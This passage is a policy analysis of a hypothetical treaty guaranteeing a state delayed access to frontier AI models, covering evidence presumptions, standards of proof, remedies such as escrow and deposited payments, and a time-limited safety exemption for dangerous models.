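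*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, contains a firmer rule. An injured person must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The manufacturer must then disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive covers harm to individuals, so a state could not use it to bring a claim over late access to a model, but the contract could follow the same steps. An informant's report that has passed the registrar's checks should be enough to make a claim plausible.

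The parties also have to choose which start date the panel will presume if the developer doesn't produce its logs. This should be the earliest possible date, such as 10 January, when the developer began testing K. K would then have been due on 9 July, and the delivery would count as 90 days late, so the developer would do better to produce its logs even if they proved the 40-day breach. If the panel instead presumed 1 March, a developer that really had started on that date would lose nothing by withholding its logs. A developer that has lost its logs innocently could rebut the presumption with its safety sign-offs or the cloud company's copies of the logs.

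### How sure the panel should be

Suppose panels hear 100 disputes, and the developer has broken its promise in 40 of them. The table sorts the cases by the strength of the evidence.

| Evidence | Real breaches | Honest developers | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: dated work and matching logs | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| Good: partial logs and several witnesses | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Mixed | 8 | 12 | 40% |
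| Weak | 4 | 43 | 9% |

A panel that acts only on strong evidence finds 16 of the 40 breaches and wrongly condemns one honest developer. If it acts whenever a breach is more likely than not, it finds 28 breaches and condemns five honest developers. If it also acts on mixed evidence, it finds 36 but condemns 17. Better records reduce both missed breaches and wrongful condemnations, which is another reason for a strong presumption against withholding them.

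The right standard depends on what each mistake costs. Let A be the cost of condemning an honest developer, B the cost of missing a real breach, and p the chance that a breach occurred. Condemning the developer is the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means when:

p > A / (A + B)

If a false accusation and a missed breach are equally harmful, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that a breach occurred. That suits a modest remedy, such as taking 40 days off the next lag. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed breach, the threshold is 90%, which suits a very large fine or a finding of fraud. A panel could apply both standards to the same case and shorten the lag without imposing the fine.

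However, a high standard of proof weakens deterrence. When ten trusted people used K on two clusters, staff reports and inspections together had a 27% chance of exposing it. With a penalty of $1.2 billion, a 20% chance is needed to deter concealment. If panels uphold only 16 of every 40 real breaches, the developer's chance of paying falls to about 11%, and the penalty would have to rise to about $2.5 billion. At the 50% standard, the chance is 19%, and $1.3 billion would be enough.

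The parties should therefore agree on both error rates before they sign. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the IAEA's goals pair a probability of detecting missing material with a probability of raising a false alarm. The agency's advisers proposed the figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

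A recipient might also make accusations to learn the developer's secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a three-quarters majority of the governing council can stop a frivolous inspection, and a state that abuses the procedure may have to pay some of the cost. A lag guarantee could make the recipient pay for a dispute it knew to be baseless, but it should not make the recipient pay merely for losing, since that would discourage it from raising honest doubts.

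### Comparing the remedies

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar bargain: states give up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists loss of that access, diplomatic isolation and referral to the Security Council as the consequences of a violation. These measures mostly work against the states that gave up weapons. Under a lag guarantee, the supplier would be the one in breach, and the recipient has no technology to withhold from it.

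| Remedy | Speed | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter lag for the next model | Months | Fair, but relies on the developer's next declared date |
| Delivery from escrow | Days | Good for registered models, none for hidden ones |
| Payment | Days from a deposit, years through courts | Good if the money is already set aside |
| Freedom to resume development | A year or more | Weak for most states acting alone |

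Shortening the lag on the next model gives the recipient back the days it lost. Suppose staff start using K's successor on 1 September. With a lag of 140 days instead of 180, the recipient gets it on 19 January instead of 28 February. This remedy needs no court and places little burden on the developer, so the developer is likely to accept it. But giving back one day for each day of delay is a poor deterrent. With a 27% chance of detection, a developer that conceals 40 days of use expects to give back about 11. The penalty would have to be about 148 days to remove the expected gain from concealment, which would leave a lag of only 32 days on the next model. The recipient would also still be relying on a start date reported by a developer that had just misreported one.

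In escrow, a third party holds something and hands it over when agreed conditions are met. For K, the developer would deposit an encrypted copy of the weights when staff began to use the model, and the custodian would run it for the recipient on day 180. The developer could not then delay delivery. The closest published ideas are for treaties between rival powers. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could seize it, or fit chips with locks so that the chips need several parties' approval to keep working.

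An escrow for K could use a lock of this kind, with the developer, the recipient and the registrar each holding a key and any two keys starting the model. The recipient could then use K without possessing the weights. The developer would still worry about theft from the extra site. If the site was in the guarantor's territory, the guarantor could order it to shut, while a site abroad might need an export licence. The bigger limit is that a developer would never deposit a model it was hiding, so escrow would have done nothing about K's 40 days. It would help if a developer refused to deliver a registered model.

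Payment can be fast if the developer deposits the money in a bank account outside its control when it signs, and the bank pays once the panel finds a breach. Without a deposit, the recipient would have to enforce an award in American courts while new models came out. Those courts may also refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is plainly out of proportion to the likely loss, so the contract should explain how the parties estimated that loss. Money does not replace the missing access because, as Leicht notes, a state cannot stockpile AI capability to cover a gap in supply. But payment is the only one of the four remedies that can be made large enough to deter a breach.

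The recipient's last resort is to resume developing frontier AI. The Iranian agreement had a similar provision, under which a participant with an unresolved complaint could stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Leicht thinks no country besides the United States and China can reach the frontier, which would leave few recipients able to make the threat convincing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12. A state that started on 16 November could have a large site by the following November, but it would still need chips, staff and a model.

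Partial freedom is more believable. After a confirmed breach, the recipient could fund a developer a little behind the frontier, as Leicht suggests European allies might do with the French company Mistral, or join a multinational project. It should not have to give notice first, because a notice period would mainly protect the developer that had just broken its promise. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a treaty limiting AI, and the draft from Scher and colleagues requires 12 months, but those periods protect the other parties from a sudden exit.

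The recipient should still finish the dispute procedure before it resumes. When Iran stopped observing some nuclear limits, the European governments argued that it had no right to, because it had never used the formal process. The agreement's text appears to support them, according to Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*. A recipient that acted on an informant's word alone could likewise be accused of committing the first breach.

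In K's case, the panel could order a payment from the deposit and a lag of 140 days for the next model, and reserve the freedom to resume for a second breach or a refusal to comply. It should also publish its finding. Finke argues that reputation is the main reason to comply with an AI agreement when no party can physically stop another. A developer that hopes to sell to other governments has a lot to lose from a public finding that it misreported a date.

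### When the developer says the model is too dangerous

The developer's strongest defence is that K would be dangerous in the recipient's hands, which can be true. A model that finds software flaws faster than the software's owners can repair them could harm people far outside both countries, and no payment would undo the damage. A clause that forced delivery despite such a danger would be reckless, and no responsible developer would sign it.

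The developer has both the evidence and a motive to exaggerate. Techzine's *Meta will not disclose high-risk and highly critical AI models* describes how Meta planned to make such decisions. Internal and external researchers would judge a model's risk, but Meta's management would appoint them, and they would rely on judgement because Meta considers the available tests too weak. Meta would restrict staff access to a high-risk model and not release it until the company had reduced the danger. Those rules make sense for a company deciding on its own products. Under a lag guarantee, they would let the developer keep using K on a limited scale and decide when the recipient could have it.

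Demanding strict proof of danger would be the wrong response. Suppose that handing over a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as withholding a safe one. By the same reasoning as for the standard of proof, the developer should withhold K if the chance of serious danger is above 1/11, or about 9%. An exemption on such weak evidence will sometimes be a mistake, and a dishonest developer could often obtain one. The conditions therefore have to make the exemption short and unprofitable:

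1. The Developer shall apply at least 30 days before the due date and name the dangerous ability.
2. An evaluator whom the Registrar chooses shall test the model and report within 15 days whether the Recipient's access, under the same monitoring as the Developer's staff, would add a serious risk.
3. During the exemption, nobody may use the model for anything but testing, including the Developer's staff, its customers and the Guarantor.
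4. On the due date, the Developer shall deliver the model without the dangerous ability. If it cannot separate the two, it shall deliver the strongest model that the evaluator clears.
5. The exemption ends after 60 days unless the evaluator renews it after new tests.
6. Once exemptions for one model total 180 days, the Recipient may resume development, even if nobody is at fault.

If K really were dangerous, an honest developer that started using it on 1 March would apply by 29 July and have the evaluator's answer by 13 August. The recipient would get a restricted version of K on 28 August, and the first review would fall on 27 October. If the exemption continued, the recipient would be free of its own promise by 24 February at the latest.

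The model clause bars the developer's own staff from using a withheld model, and paragraph 3 extends that ban to customers and the guarantor. The developer then gains little by falsely claiming that K is dangerous, because it loses K's help for as long as the recipient does. Without the extension, a developer could call K's hacking skills too dangerous for the recipient while selling them to 50 American companies.

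The substitute in paragraph 4 may lack the ability the recipient wanted. A state that needs K to defend its networks gains little from a version that refuses all work on security flaws. If the evaluator thinks a small group could use the full model safely, the recipient's defenders should be in that group. If it thinks nobody could, the recipient at least knows that no customer or ally is using the ability against it or ahead of it, provided that paragraph 3 is being followed. Inspectors would have to check the logs to confirm that it is.

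The review date puts the burden on whoever wants to prolong the exemption. If the developer had to be persuaded to end it, a temporary safety measure could become permanent, and the promise would be empty for the strongest models. The evaluator may also be too cautious, since it will be blamed more for wrongly clearing a model than for withholding one. Paragraph 6 limits the damage from such caution by treating a long exemption as a failure of the bargain and giving the recipient its freedom back without accusing anyone.

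K's actual developer could not use this defence in the October dispute, because it did not apply by 29 July, its staff kept using K throughout, and it delivered K on 7 October without claiming that anything had changed. It might instead blame a shortage of chips. Leicht warns that AI exporters can cite practical constraints that no contract covers. The contract should therefore make safety the developer's only excuse for late delivery and require it to reserve enough computing capacity for the recipient in advance.
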